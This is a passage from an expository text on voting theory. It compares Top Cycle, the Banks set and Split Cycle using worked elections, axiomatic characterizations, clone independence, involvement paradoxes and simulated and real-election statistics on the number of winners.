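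- Terms and separators beat those that come later in the list, except that a term beats its own opposite in an earlier clause. If p is in one clause and "not p" in a later one, then p beats the separator between them, the separator beats "not p", and "not p" beats p. The chain cannot contain this cycle, so it cannot use both terms.

Thus d is a Banks winner exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A puzzle with three clauses needs 17 candidates, and each extra clause adds six.

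Computing the Banks set is NP-hard even with only five voters, as Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017) show in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*. A fixed number of voters cannot produce every majority graph, but five can produce graphs complicated enough to make the problem hard. The difficulty depends on the number of candidates, so it could be a problem when a few search engines act as the voters and rank thousands of web pages.

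The hardness result matters little in practice for ordinary elections. A candidate who beats k others can head at most 2^k chains, counting the chain that contains only that candidate. With ten candidates and no Condorcet winner, k is at most 8, so each candidate heads at most 256 chains. A candidate who beats 30 others could head up to about a billion, and one who beats 50 could head up to about 10^15. Sensible programs skip most of these chains, but the number they check can still grow exponentially.

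Before starting such a search, an organiser should remove everyone outside the Smith set and then every covered candidate. Banks proved that, when no pair is tied, the Banks set always lies inside the Top Cycle found among the uncovered candidates alone, and that the two sets are the same if this Top Cycle has four or fewer members. In the seven-candidate example, this Top Cycle is {X, Y, Z}, because each of the three beats W. Removing candidates who are covered within the uncovered set would be a mistake, because it can eliminate Banks winners.

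The gap in difficulty between finding and recognising winners can be even wider. Dickey and Terzoglou (2026), in *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness*, study the tournament equilibrium set, a refinement of the Banks set that Thomas Schwartz proposed in 1990. They construct elections in which finding one winner takes time proportional to the square of the number of candidates, but deciding whether a given candidate is a winner is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder than NP-complete.

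### Winners among those who beat a candidate

In the table of agendas for Election 1, the winner is always the Condorcet winner among the candidates who beat the last candidate on the agenda. This is an example of strong retentiveness. A method has this property if, for every candidate a, anyone who wins the election among only the candidates who beat a also wins the full election.

If x is a Banks winner among the candidates who beat a, then x is also a Banks winner in the full election. Suppose x heads a maximal chain among those candidates. Everyone in the chain beats a, so we can add a at the bottom. Anyone who beat everyone in this longer chain would also beat a, so they would be one of those candidates and could be added to the top of the original chain. That is impossible because the original chain is maximal. So nobody beats everyone in the longer chain, and x is a Banks winner in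 the full election.

In *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments*, Brandt (2008) proves that the Banks set is the smallest set of winners that strong retentiveness allows. In other words, every method with the property that uses only the majority graph must elect all the Banks winners in elections without tied pairs. The chain A over D over C in Election 1 shows why. Only A and D beat C, and A beats D. An election with A alone must elect A. By strong retentiveness, A must then win the election between A and D, and therefore also the full election. The same argument works for the top of any maximal chain.

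Whether the Banks set is attractive depends on how we regard strong retentiveness. If a loses to several candidates, it is reasonable to think the best of them should be in contention. However, the property treats a one-vote win over a the same as a landslide. B is a Banks winner in Election 1 because it beats A 23–19, and it would remain one if it lost to D by 41 to 1 instead of 24 to 18.

### Near-identical candidates

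Candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, as may happen when a party nominates two very similar candidates. A method is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone does not change whether the group wins or whether any candidate outside the group wins. Composition consistency is a stronger condition. It requires a method to choose the same winners as it would if we first treated each group of clones as one candidate, found the winning groups, and then held a separate election inside each winning group.

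The Banks set is composition-consistent. Suppose D in Election 1 has a near-twin, E, who is next to D on every ballot and loses to D. If D and E are treated as one candidate, the winners are A, B and the pair {D, E}. D beats E, so the Banks set is still {A, B, D}. Top Cycle would elect all five candidates, including E, because E beats B, B beats A, and A beats D.

This works in general because a candidate outside a group of clones has the same result against all of them. The groups represented in a maximal chain therefore form a maximal chain of groups, and the chain's members from each of these groups form a maximal chain within that group. The chain's top candidate is the top of the maximal chain inside the top group.

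Most methods that are independent of clones are not composition-consistent. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) shows that Split Cycle is one of these. In its example, six voters submit bcad, five dcba, two adbc and two adcb. Candidates b and c are clones because they are next to each other on all 15 ballots, and b beats c by 8 to 7. Split Cycle elects both b and c. The Banks set contains a, b and d but not c, because b beats both c and a, the only candidate c beats.

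Berker and colleagues suggest that this matters for how parties behave. If a method is only independent of clones, running an extra candidate cannot remove a party from the winners, but it can change which of the party's candidates wins.

### Tied pairs

Banks assumed an odd number of voters who rank every candidate, so that no pair could tie. If ties are possible, we have to decide whether tied candidates can belong to the same chain. Holliday and colleagues build chains only from wins, so a chain cannot contain a tied pair. The proof that Banks winners belong to the Smith set and the argument about clones both still work with this definition.

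In the version of Election 1 where A and D tie, the maximal chains are D over C over B, A over C, and B over A. The winners are still A, B and D. B wins even though D beats B and nobody beats D.

With farsighted voters, the result depends on how the committee breaks tied votes. Suppose ties go to the candidate who is later on the agenda, as when a committee keeps the status quo unless a majority wants to change it. If A is last, only B, and not D, can win the final vote against A, so B wins, as before. A, B and D can each win under some agenda.

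If ties go to the candidate who is earlier on the agenda, D wins a final vote against A. A majority prefers D to B, so when A is last, the voters no longer have a reason to choose B. Under this rule, only A and D can win, whatever the agenda.

Banks and Bordes (1988), in *Voting games, indifference, and consistent sequential choice rules*, define four versions of the Banks set for cases where the majority relation can have ties. They show that two of them give the outcomes of a voting game under different tie-breaking assumptions. They also compare how few winners each version leaves and which consistency conditions it satisfies. A committee with an even number of members can have majority ties, so if it wants to use the Banks set, it has to specify which version it means before the vote.

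## Finding the Split Cycle winners

Top Cycle and the Banks set would elect the same candidates in Election 1 even if A's 22–20 win over D were a landslide. Split Cycle takes the sizes of the wins into account. When majority preferences run in a circle, it ignores the weakest win in the circle. Holliday and Pacuit describe the method in two steps:

1. In every majority cycle, mark the win with the smallest margin. If several wins in a cycle share the smallest margin, mark all of them.
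2. After going through all the cycles, discard the marked wins.

The remaining wins count as defeats, and a candidate wins the election if nobody defeats them. Election 1 has three cycles:

| Cycle | Margins | Weakest win |
|---|---|---|
| A→C→B→A | 12, 8, 4 | B→A |
| A→D→B→A | 2, 6, 4 | A→D |
| A→D→C→B→A | 2, 10, 8, 4 | A→D |

We discard B→A and A→D, which leaves A→C, D→C, C→B and D→B. No candidate now defeats A or D, so they are the Split Cycle winners. Top Cycle elects all four candidates, and the Banks set elects A, B and D.

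We need to finish marking before discarding any wins, because otherwise the result can depend on which cycle we check first. All three cycles contain B→A, so dropping that win right after checking the first cycle would leave no cycles. A→D would then survive and A would win alone. Starting with either of the other cycles would instead give a tie between A and D.

In the Govan ward, the weakest win in the cycle is Hunter's over Dornan, by 21 votes. Split Cycle discards it, so Dornan is the only winner. Top Cycle and the Banks set elect all three.

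On the ballots abc, bca and cab, we mark all three wins and elect all three candidates, as anonymity and neutrality require. A tied pair has no win to mark or discard, so a candidate who wins or ties every comparison is always elected.

### When a win is a defeat

The splitting number of a cycle is the smallest margin in it. Candidate a defeats candidate b if a's margin over b is positive and greater than the splitting number of every majority cycle that contains both. These cycles visit each candidate only once.

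This definition gives the same result as the two steps, even though it also considers cycles that contain a and b but not a's win over b. For example, A→D→C→B→A contains A and C but not the win A→C. Replacing A→D→C with A→C gives the shorter cycle A→C→B→A. If A→C is not a weakest win there, some win on the path from C back to A has a smaller margin. The longer cycle also contains that win, so its splitting number is below the margin of A→C too. The same argument works for any pair.

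There is always at least one winner, because defeats never form a cycle. A cycle of defeats would be a majority cycle, and we would have discarded its weakest win. If there were no winner, every candidate would be defeated by another. We could then start with any candidate, move to one who defeats them, and repeat this. Since there are finitely many candidates, we would eventually return to one we had already visited, which would give a cycle of defeats.

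Tracing defeats backwards from any loser always ends at a winner. In Election 1, C defeats B and A defeats C, so tracing back from B leads to C and then to A.

### Testing one win at a time

Listing all the cycles is only practical when there are few candidates. With ten candidates, there would be about 3,400 majority cycles on average if a coin toss decided each of the 45 pairs.

A faster test uses paths, where the strength of a path is the smallest margin along it. Holliday and Pacuit prove that a defeats b exactly when a's margin over b is positive and greater than the strength of the strongest path from b back to a. Every cycle containing a→b consists of that win and a path from b back to a, so the win is a weakest one in the cycle exactly when the path is at least as strong as the win.

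| Win in Election 1 | Margin | Strongest path back | Strength | Defeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→C | 12 | C→B→A | 4 | Yes |
| D→C | 10 | C→B→A→D | 2 | Yes |
| C→B | 8 | B→A→C | 4 | Yes |
| D→B | 6 | B→A→D | 2 | Yes |
| B→A | 4 | A→C→B | 8 | No |
| A→D | 2 | D→B→A | 4 | No |

*An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2022) gives a form of the test that is easy to use by hand. We cross out every win smaller than the one being tested and check whether the loser can still reach the winner by following the arrows. If it can't, the winner defeats the loser. To test D's win over B by 6, we cross out B→A and A→D. B then has no wins left and cannot reach D, so D defeats B.

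A computer can find all the strongest paths with the Floyd–Warshall algorithm. It starts with a table of margins, with zeros for losses and ties. It then takes each candidate k in turn and checks, for every other pair i and j, whether the path from i to j through k is stronger than the strongest found so far. With ten candidates, this takes 720 checks. Holliday and Pacuit adapted the procedure from Markus Schulze's calculation for his method, Beat Path.

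To show that a candidate won, we need one path for each of the candidate's losses. D's only loss in Election 1 is to A, by 2, and the path D→B→A has strength 4. A's only loss is to B, by 4, and the path A→C→B has strength 8.

### Candidates who cannot win

Split Cycle satisfies the Smith criterion. Suppose a is in the Smith set and b is outside it. Then a beats b, and no path leads from b back to a, because no outsider beats a member of the Smith set. So a's win over b is not in any cycle, and a defeats b.

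It follows that a Condorcet winner defeats everybody else. A candidate who loses every comparison can never win, because no cycle can contain them.

Holliday and Pacuit also prove that deleting candidates outside the Smith set never changes the winners. A cycle cannot leave the Smith set and come back, so candidates outside it don't affect which members defeat each other. We can therefore find the Smith set first and test only the wins inside it.

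Like the Banks set, Split Cycle never elects a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival. A unanimous win has a margin equal to the number of voters, so it could be a weakest win in a cycle only if every other win in the cycle were unanimous too. Every voter would then have circular preferences, which a ranked ballot doesn't allow. On the ballots abcd, bcda and cdab, every voter ranks c above d, so c defeats d, and the winners are a, b and c. The winners are the same in the 3,000-voter version, where c's margin over d is 2,980 and every other margin is 1,000.

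### Election 2

Election 2 has the same majority graph as Election 1 but different margins. Debord's construction gives 42 ballots for it: 10 CBAD, 6 DACB, 5 BACD, 5 DCBA, 4 ADBC, 4 DBAC, 3 CADB, 2 DCAB, 2 BADC and 1 ACBD.

| Win in Election 2 | Votes | Margin | Strongest path back | Strength | Defeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C→B | 27–15 | 12 | B→A→D→C | 4 | Yes |
| B→A | 26–16 | 10 | A→D→B | 6 | Yes |
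| A→D | 25–17 | 8 | D→B→A | 6 | Yes |
| D→B | 24–18 | 6 | B→A→D | 8 | No |
| D→C | 23–19 | 4 | C→B→A→D | 8 | No |
| A→C | 22–20 | 2 | C→B→A | 10 | No |

Split Cycle elects only C. The Banks set depends only on the majority graph, so it is still {A, B, D}, and the two methods have no winner in common.

The disagreement is about whether the size of a win matters. D covers C, as in Election 1, so if we ignore the size of wins, it is hard to justify electing C. But C does better than D against both of the other candidates. C beats B by 12 votes while D beats B by 6, and C loses to A by 2 while D loses to A by 8. C's largest loss is by 4 votes, and every other candidate has a loss of at least 8.

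Election 2 also shows that defeats need not put the candidates in order. C defeats B and B defeats A, but C does not defeat A, who beat C by two votes. A still loses the election because B defeats A, even though C defeats B.

C's victory is an example of a general result. Holliday and Pacuit prove that, when no pair is tied, we can make any member of the Top Cycle the only Split Cycle winner by choosing suitable margins, without reversing any arrow. We find the shortest paths from that candidate to each of the others and give the wins on those paths larger margins than the rest. From C, these paths are C→B, C→B→A and C→B→A→D, and their three wins have the largest margins in Election 2.

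### Why some wins do not count

Holliday and Pacuit base the method on three ideas.

**Split Cycle raises the threshold for a defeat when candidates form a cycle, but only enough to break the cycle.** Normally one candidate defeats another by getting more votes head-to-head. In Govan, Dornan, Flanagan and Hunter would then defeat one another in a cycle. If we require a win by more than 21 votes, Hunter's win no longer counts but Dornan's and Flanagan's do, so the cycle breaks. Top Cycle in effect makes the threshold infinite for candidates in a cycle.

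**Only cycles containing both candidates affect whether one defeats the other.** Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by three votes, and all three beat d by one vote. A one-vote win would not be enough for a defeat inside the cycle, but d is not in the cycle, so a, b and c all defeat d. Minimax, which elects the candidate whose largest loss is smallest, would elect d, even though d lost to everybody.

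Under Split Cycle, one candidate can defeat another only by beating them head-to-head. Beat Path does not require this. Under Beat Path, x defeats y if the strongest path from x to y is stronger than the strongest path from y to x. In Election 1, the strongest path from D to A has strength 4, while the strongest path from A to D has strength 2. D therefore defeats A under Beat Path and is the only winner, although 22 voters prefer A to D and only 20 prefer D to A.

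Holliday and Pacuit think it would be hard to justify this to A's supporters. They also point out that indirect defeats can lead to reversals. Suppose the same 42 voters keep their preferences between A and D but move both to the top of their ballots, above B and C. A is now the Condorcet winner, so A defeats D, whereas D defeated A before. Split Cycle never reverses a defeat like this, because D can't defeat A while more voters prefer A to D.

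A supporter of Beat Path could reply that Split Cycle also relies on indirect comparisons, since it uses the path D→B→A to cancel A's win over D, and ask why the same path isn't strong enough for D to defeat A. Ding and colleagues answer that the second conclusion needs an extra assumption. If D defeats B and B defeats A, then A cannot defeat D without creating a cycle of defeats. To conclude that D defeats A, we would also have to assume that defeat carries over along the path, and there is no obvious reason to assume this.

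This answer is convincing if defeats are supposed to explain to a candidate's supporters why that candidate lost, but less so if the aim is to find the strongest candidate overall, since D's only loss in Election 1 is smaller than A's. If only direct defeats count, A and D both win, so the election still needs a tie-break. *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* (2025) lists Beat Path among the refinements of Split Cycle, so every Beat Path winner is also a Split Cycle winner.

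Split Cycle can also elect candidates outside the Schwartz set when there are tied pairs, because it requires direct defeats. In the version of Election 1 where A and D tie, the Schwartz set contains only D, but Split Cycle still elects both A and D. It discards B's win over A, as before, and D cannot defeat A because they tie.

### Earlier versions of the method

Other people had come up with nearly the same method before Holliday and Pacuit, who learned of this only after writing their paper. In 2000, Steve Eppley described the "Beatpath Criterion Method" on the Election-Methods mailing list. It works like Split Cycle but measures a win by the number of voters who support it instead of by the margin. On complete ballots, the two methods choose the same winners.

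Jobst Heitzig twice came close to defining Split Cycle. In a 2002 paper he treated a majority win over a candidate as an argument against that candidate, which could be countered by a path of majority wins from that candidate back to the one who beat it. Split Cycle satisfies the conditions he stated, as do Beat Path and ranked pairs, but the rules he then defined used a stronger condition, which leads to Beat Path. In 2004 he posted a definition of the "immune set" on the same mailing list. It differs from the definition of the Split Cycle winners only in requiring the path back to be stronger than the loss, rather than at least as strong.

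The difference matters only when margins are equal. On the ballots abc, bca and cab, each candidate's path back to the one who beats them is exactly as strong as the loss, so no candidate would be immune under the stricter wording. *Conquering the Multiverse* (2025) uses "immune" for the Split Cycle winners, with the definition that always leaves at least one.

### Conditions that single out Split Cycle

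We can also arrive at Split Cycle by deciding which conditions a rule for defeats should satisfy. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, begin with five conditions that most known rules meet:

- **Anonymity and neutrality:** the names of voters and candidates make no difference.
- **Availability:** every election has at least one undefeated candidate.
- **Homogeneity:** if x defeats y, this is still true after we double every ballot.
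- **Monotonicity:** in a two-candidate election, if x defeats y and another voter switches to x, then x still defeats y.
- **Neutral reversal:** adding two exactly opposite ballots changes nothing.

The sixth condition is a weaker version of Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. Arrow's condition implies that whether x defeats y depends only on how voters rank x against y. Holliday and Pacuit argue that this ignores cycles. On the ballots abc, bac and cab, a majority ranks a above b and a majority ranks a above c, so a should defeat b. If the second voter switches to bca, no voter's ranking of a against b changes, but the ballots now form a symmetric cycle. If a defeats b, then by symmetry b defeats c and c defeats a, which leaves no winner. So a can no longer defeat b.

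Their replacement, Coherent IIA, applies only when the second election is no more cyclic than the first. Suppose x defeats y in the first election, and in the second some of the other candidates have dropped out, or some margins other than that of x over y have shrunk or disappeared. If every voter still ranks x and y in the same order, x must still defeat y.

Holliday and Pacuit prove that every defeat under any rule that meets all six conditions is also a Split Cycle defeat, so Split Cycle refines every such rule. B's win over A in Election 1 illustrates the proof. Suppose B defeats A under some rule that meets the conditions.

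1. Remove D and reduce the margins of A→C and C→B to 4, the same as B→A. By Coherent IIA, B still defeats A.
2. We can choose the 42 ballots so that 12 voters cast four each of ACB, CBA and BAC, and the other 30 form 15 pairs with opposite ballots. Then 23 voters rank B above A and 19 rank A above B, just as in Election 1, so nobody has to change their order of A and B.
3. By neutral reversal, we can remove the 15 pairs without changing any defeats.
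4. The remaining 12 ballots treat the three candidates symmetrically. If B defeats A, then A defeats C and C defeats B, so nobody is undefeated. This contradicts availability.

So B cannot defeat A under any such rule. The same argument works for any win that Split Cycle discards, though it sometimes requires adding voters first, which homogeneity and neutral reversal allow.

The six conditions also allow rules that produce far fewer defeats. A rule under which nobody defeats anybody satisfies all six. So does a rule under which x defeats y only if x beats y and no cycle contains both. When no pair is tied, the undefeated candidates under that rule are exactly the Top Cycle. Because the conditions allow more than one rule, Holliday and Pacuit in 2020 could single out Split Cycle only as the rule with the most defeats among those that satisfy them.

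Ding and colleagues removed this limitation with two more conditions:

- **Coherent Defeat:** if x beats y and no majority cycle contains both, then x defeats y.
- **Positive Involvement in Defeat:** if x does not defeat y, adding a voter who ranks y above x does not make x defeat y.

They prove that any rule with these two properties must recognize every Split Cycle defeat. Together with the earlier theorem, this makes Split Cycle the only rule that satisfies all eight conditions. Their proof adds voters who rank the loser above the winner. In Election 1, C beats B by 8, and every path from B back to C goes through B→A, which has a margin of 4. Suppose four new voters submit DABC. B and A now tie, so B beats nobody, and there is no path from B back to C. C still beats B by 4, so C defeats B in the enlarged election by Coherent Defeat. All four new voters prefer B to C, so they cannot have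 caused this defeat, and C must already have defeated B in Election 1.

In general, each new ballot lowers the margin being tested by one and also lowers the margin of some win on every path back. The paths start out weaker than the win being tested, so they disappear first. Ding and colleagues also prove versions for methods that return only a set of winners and for ballots with ties.

The case for Split Cycle rests mainly on Coherent IIA. Together with anonymity, neutrality and monotonicity, this condition implies that a candidate can only defeat someone they beat head-to-head. Anyone who accepts indirect defeats, as in Beat Path, has to reject Coherent IIA. The theorems do not settle whether to accept indirect defeats, but they show that Split Cycle is the only rule that satisfies all the conditions.

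### Clones

Split Cycle is independent of clones, so adding a clone never changes whether a member of the clone group wins or whether a given outsider wins. This is because an outsider has the same margin against every clone. If a cycle passes through several clones and at least one outsider, we can replace all the clones with a single one without introducing any new margins. The new cycle's splitting number is then at least as high as the old one's. The threshold for a defeat between an outsider and a clone is therefore the same however many clones there are.

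If every clone loses, an outsider must defeat at least one of them, because the clones cannot all be defeated by other clones without forming a cycle of defeats. That outsider then defeats every clone, so removing one clone does not make any of the others win.

Split Cycle can still elect two clones at once, as it does with b and c in Berker and colleagues' 15-voter example. The cycle b→c→a→d→b has margins of 1, 7, 5 and 3, so Split Cycle discards its weakest win, b's over c.

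### New voters

Two other conditions describe what should happen when more people vote. Positive involvement means that a winner still wins after we add voters who rank that candidate first. Negative involvement means that a loser still loses after we add voters who rank that candidate last. Theorists call violations of these conditions "strong no show paradoxes", because the added voters would have done better by not voting.

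Top Cycle and the Banks set both violate positive involvement. Suppose c beats a by 5, a beats b by 3 and b beats c by 1. Both methods elect all three candidates. If two more voters rank a first, c second and b third, c beats a by 3 and b by 1. This makes c the Condorcet winner, so adding two voters who ranked a first removes a from the winners. Split Cycle elects only c in both cases.

Split Cycle satisfies both conditions. Adding a ballot with x in first place lowers every margin against x by one and lowers the strength of a path from x to another candidate by at most one. If the path back was at least as strong as x's loss, it still is, unless the margin was only 1, in which case the loss becomes a tie. Similarly, for negative involvement, a ballot with x in last place adds one to the margin of whoever defeats x and at most one to the strength of x's path back.

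Beat Path, ranked pairs and instant runoff all violate negative involvement. In 2023, Holliday and Pacuit knew of no method other than Split Cycle that satisfied both negative involvement and independence of clones.

Split Cycle does not satisfy a more demanding condition called participation. In Holliday and Pacuit's version, if x is the only winner and we add voters who all rank x above y, then y should not become the only winner. Holliday and Pacuit show that adding two such voters can make y the only winner. In the following example, both new voters submit the ballot cbda.

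| Pair | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|
| d→c | 7 | 5 |
| b→a | 5 | 7 |
| a→d | 5 | 3 |
| c→b | 3 | 5 |
| a and c | a wins by 1 | c wins by 1 |
| b and d | d wins by 1 | b wins by 1 |

Before the two new ballots are added, b is the only Split Cycle winner. After one is added, b and d tie. After both are added, d wins alone, even though both new voters prefer b to d. Their ballots also rank d above a, so a no longer defeats d, and c above b, so c now defeats b.

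Holliday and Pacuit do not count this as a flaw. Swapping the names of a and c, and of b and d, turns the margins before the new ballots into the margins after them. Any method that uses only the margins and treats the candidates equally must therefore elect d in the second election if it elected b in the first. A single new voter can never have such a large effect under Split Cycle, because a sole winner always remains among the winners after one more ballot.

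## How many winners each method leaves

A quasi-resolute method always picks a single winner in uniquely weighted elections, where symmetry cannot force a tie. Holliday and colleagues classify Beat Path, ranked pairs and minimax as quasi-resolute. Top Cycle, the Banks set and Split Cycle are not quasi-resolute, as Election 1 proves.

| Method | Winners in Election 1 | Winners in Election 2 |
|---|---|---|
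| Top Cycle | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| Banks set | A, B, D | A, B, D |
| Split Cycle | A, D | C |

One bad election is enough for a method to fail the test, so knowing that a method fails is little help in predicting how often ties will happen or how large they will be. Split Cycle differs greatly from the other two methods in both respects.

### Winning alone under Top Cycle and the Banks set

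Top Cycle leaves a single winner only when the Smith set has one member. That member beats every other candidate, so it is the Condorcet winner.

The same is true of the Banks set when no pair is tied. Suppose a Banks winner x loses to some candidate y. Then y over x is a chain, and we can add candidates until it is maximal. The candidate at the top is then a Banks winner who beats x, so x does not win alone. A candidate who wins alone must therefore beat everybody, since there are no ties.

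When no pair is tied, Top Cycle and the Banks set each leave either one winner or at least three. If Top Cycle left two, one of them would beat the other and everybody outside, so it would be the Condorcet winner and the only winner. If the Banks set had two members and there were no Condorcet winner, each would have to lose to another Banks winner, so the two would have to beat each other, which is impossible.

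Top Cycle and the Banks set don't depend on the sizes of the margins, so a large electorate does not help narrow the result to one winner. With random ballots, both methods leave at least three winners whenever there is no Condorcet winner, which happens in about 18% of large elections with four candidates and about 49% with ten.

### Split Cycle with three and four candidates

*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) gives the margins for a three-candidate school board election in Oakland, California, in 2022. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Top Cycle and the Banks set elect all three. Split Cycle discards Manigo's win and elects Hutchinson, who also won the actual instant-runoff count.

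Split Cycle always picks exactly one winner in a uniquely weighted election with three candidates. If there is a Condorcet winner, Split Cycle picks that candidate. Otherwise, the three candidates form a cycle, and Split Cycle discards only the smallest win. The other two wins are against different candidates, so one candidate is left undefeated.

With four candidates and no ties, there are only four majority graphs, apart from renaming the candidates. Two have a Condorcet winner. In the third, three candidates form a cycle and each beats the fourth candidate, so Split Cycle again picks one of the three. Only the fourth graph, that of Elections 1 and 2, can leave two Split Cycle winners.

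Whether Split Cycle leaves one winner or two here depends on the relative sizes of the wins. The six wins can be ordered by size in 720 ways. Checking when each pair of candidates can survive together shows that 104 of these orders leave two winners and 616 leave one. Harrison-Trainor calculates that this graph appears in about 9% of large random elections with four candidates. If all 720 orders were equally likely, Split Cycle would leave two winners in about 1.3% of such elections.

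### Split Cycle's worst case

Holliday and Pacuit prove that in a uniquely weighted election with three or more candidates, Split Cycle always eliminates at least two of them. The largest win in the election, by a over b, cannot be the weakest win in any cycle, so a defeats b. The largest win over anyone other than b, by c over d, cannot be the weakest in a cycle either. Any cycle that contains it has at least three wins, and only one of them can be over b, so at least one other win in the cycle is smaller than c's win over d. Therefore c defeats d. In Election 1, the largest win is A's over C, and the largest win over anyone else is C's over B, so Split Cycle eliminates B and C and leaves A and D.

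They also show that for any number of candidates from four up, some uniquely weighted election eliminates only two. We can construct one by choosing two candidates, P and Q, who will lose. Everyone else beats P by very large margins, P beats Q by a slightly smaller one, and Q beats everyone else by smaller ones still. The others beat each other by the smallest margins of all. With five candidates, the margins could be:

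| Win | Margin |
|---|---|
| X→P, Y→P, Z→P | 20, 18, 16 |
| P→Q | 14 |
| Q→X, Q→Y, Q→Z | 12, 10, 8 |
| X→Y, Y→Z, X→Z | 6, 4, 2 |

Q's win over X is the weakest in the cycle Q→X→P→Q, so Split Cycle discards it, and it discards Q's wins over Y and Z for the same reason. X's win over Y is the weakest in the cycle X→Y→P→Q→X, and similar cycles cancel X's and Y's wins over Z. This leaves X, Y and Z undefeated, so three of the five candidates win. The same construction with ten candidates leaves eight winners.

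Elections with many Split Cycle winners are extremely rare among random ballots. Harrison-Trainor simulated a million large elections with ten candidates, and none left more than five Split Cycle winners. Top Cycle and the Banks set can elect every candidate regardless of the margins. For example, if five candidates are arranged in a circle and each beats the next two, both methods elect all five.

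### Rejectability

We might hope that larger wins would reduce several winners to one. Holliday and Pacuit call this property rejectability. A method satisfies it if, whenever there are several winners, we can make any one of them the only winner by adding voters without shrinking or reversing any existing win. If we could reverse wins, we could turn the chosen candidate into the Condorcet winner, and the condition would be trivial.

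In Election 1, Split Cycle leaves A and D tied. Suppose two new voters submit ADBC and two submit CBAD. This raises A's margin over D from 2 to 6 and leaves the other margins unchanged. The strongest path from D back to A has strength 4, so A now defeats D and wins alone. If we instead add three voters with BACD and three with DCBA, B's margin over A rises from 4 to 10. The path A→C→B has a strength of only 8, so B now defeats A. D still defeats B and C, and wins alone.

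To show that this works in general, take a Split Cycle winner x, let n be the largest margin in the election, and suppose that no pair is tied.

1. Raise every margin to n + 1.
2. For each other candidate, find the shortest paths from x to that candidate, and raise the margins on these paths to n + 3.

A path leads from x to every other candidate. If x beats a candidate, the path is a single arrow. If a candidate beats x, Split Cycle must have discarded that win because a path leads back from x to that candidate. Each win with margin n + 3 leads one step further from x, so these wins can't form a cycle by themselves. Any cycle containing one also contains a smaller win, with margin n + 1. The wins with margin n + 3 are therefore all defeats, and each candidate other than x suffers at least one. Split Cycle always leaves some candidate undefeated, so x wins alone.

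The increases are all odd, so by Debord's theorem some set of ballots produces them. Holliday and Pacuit also cover elections with tied pairs, by adding copies of a suitable set of ballots until the copies outweigh the original ballots.

No anonymous and neutral method that uses only the majority graph can satisfy rejectability. Such a method must elect all three candidates on the ballots abc, bca and cab. Every other three-candidate cycle has the same majority graph, so the method must elect all three there too, whatever the margins. In Oakland, even if Resnick had beaten Manigo by 20,000 votes and Hutchinson had beaten Resnick by 20,000, Top Cycle and the Banks set would still have elected all three because Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46 votes.

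Using the margins does not guarantee rejectability either. Weighted covering eliminates x only if some y beats x and has at least as good a margin as x against every other candidate. In a cycle of three, the candidate who beats x loses to the one x beats, so weighted covering eliminates nobody, whatever the margins.

Rejectability matters if a landslide should count for more than a narrow win, but someone who thinks that only the direction of each majority matters has no reason to want it. Rejectability doesn't limit the number of voters needed. A stricter condition, single-voter resolvability, requires that one new ballot be enough, and Split Cycle fails it in Election 1.

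### Averages for random ballots

Holliday and Pacuit estimated the typical number of winners by simulating ten million elections for each number of candidates, using the random model known as impartial culture with a very large electorate.

The margins of a large electorate follow a bell curve, so they can be simulated from their correlations without generating any ballots. A random voter is equally likely to rank A above both B and C, between them, or below both. The voter's choices between A and B and between A and C therefore agree (both for A or both against) two times out of three, which gives the two margins a correlation of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Margins between pairs with no candidate in common are uncorrelated. Harrison-Trainor's method draws independent random numbers from a bell curve and combines them so that they have these correlations. Each set of numbers serves as the margins of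 one election.

| Average number of winners | 3 candidates | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split Cycle | 1 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.42 | 1.62 |
| Banks set | 1.18 | 1.35 | 1.71 | at most 2.47 | at most 4.55 | at most 6.84 |
| Top Cycle | 1.18 | 1.44 | 2.21 | 4.68 | 13.52 | 22.90 |

The Banks figures are Holliday and Pacuit's averages for the uncovered set, so they are exact for up to six candidates and upper limits for seven or more. With ten candidates, the Banks average is at least 1.98, because the method leaves three or more winners in the 49% of elections without a Condorcet winner.

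With ten candidates, Top Cycle leaves an average of 4.68 winners. It leaves one winner in 51% of elections, so the other 49% must average about 8.5. When there is no Condorcet winner, Top Cycle therefore typically eliminates only one or two of the ten candidates. Split Cycle still picks a single winner in about 70% of these elections.

Harrison-Trainor's simulations show how the Split Cycle winners are distributed:

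| Candidates | One winner | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.8% | 3.2% | 0.1% | – |
| 10 | 85.3% | 13.1% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 56.6% | 28.5% | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 43.4% | 30.0% | 16.6% | 10.2% |

The best-known result on the size of the Banks set seems much more pessimistic. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) credits Fey (2008) with showing that the Banks set probably includes everybody when there are many candidates. In his model, a coin toss decides each pair of candidates, without any voters. With ten candidates, a Condorcet winner appears only 2% of the time in this model, compared with 51% for random ballots. The choice of model makes less difference for Top Cycle when there are many candidates. The same paper reports that Bell (1981) found that Top Cycle then elects everybody with high probability under random ballots too.

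The same paper describes experiments by Brandt and Seedig (2016) on how far different methods narrow the field. The experiments used random ballots and two models in which voters tend to agree. In Mallows models, ballots cluster around one or more typical rankings, and in urn models, each ballot drawn makes identical ballots more likely. Most methods eliminated far more candidates than the coin-toss results suggest.

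Some methods that use only the majority graph are more selective than the Banks set. However, according to *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (2020), the methods known for leaving few winners are not composition-consistent, so they lack the Banks set's protection against near-identical candidates.

### How often real elections have several winners

Real voters agree with each other much more than random ones do. Todd and Volić looked for Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots:

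| Collection | Elections | No Condorcet winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections, 1998–2024 | 538 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 | 1.3% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections, 2015–2023 | 328 | 0 | 0% |
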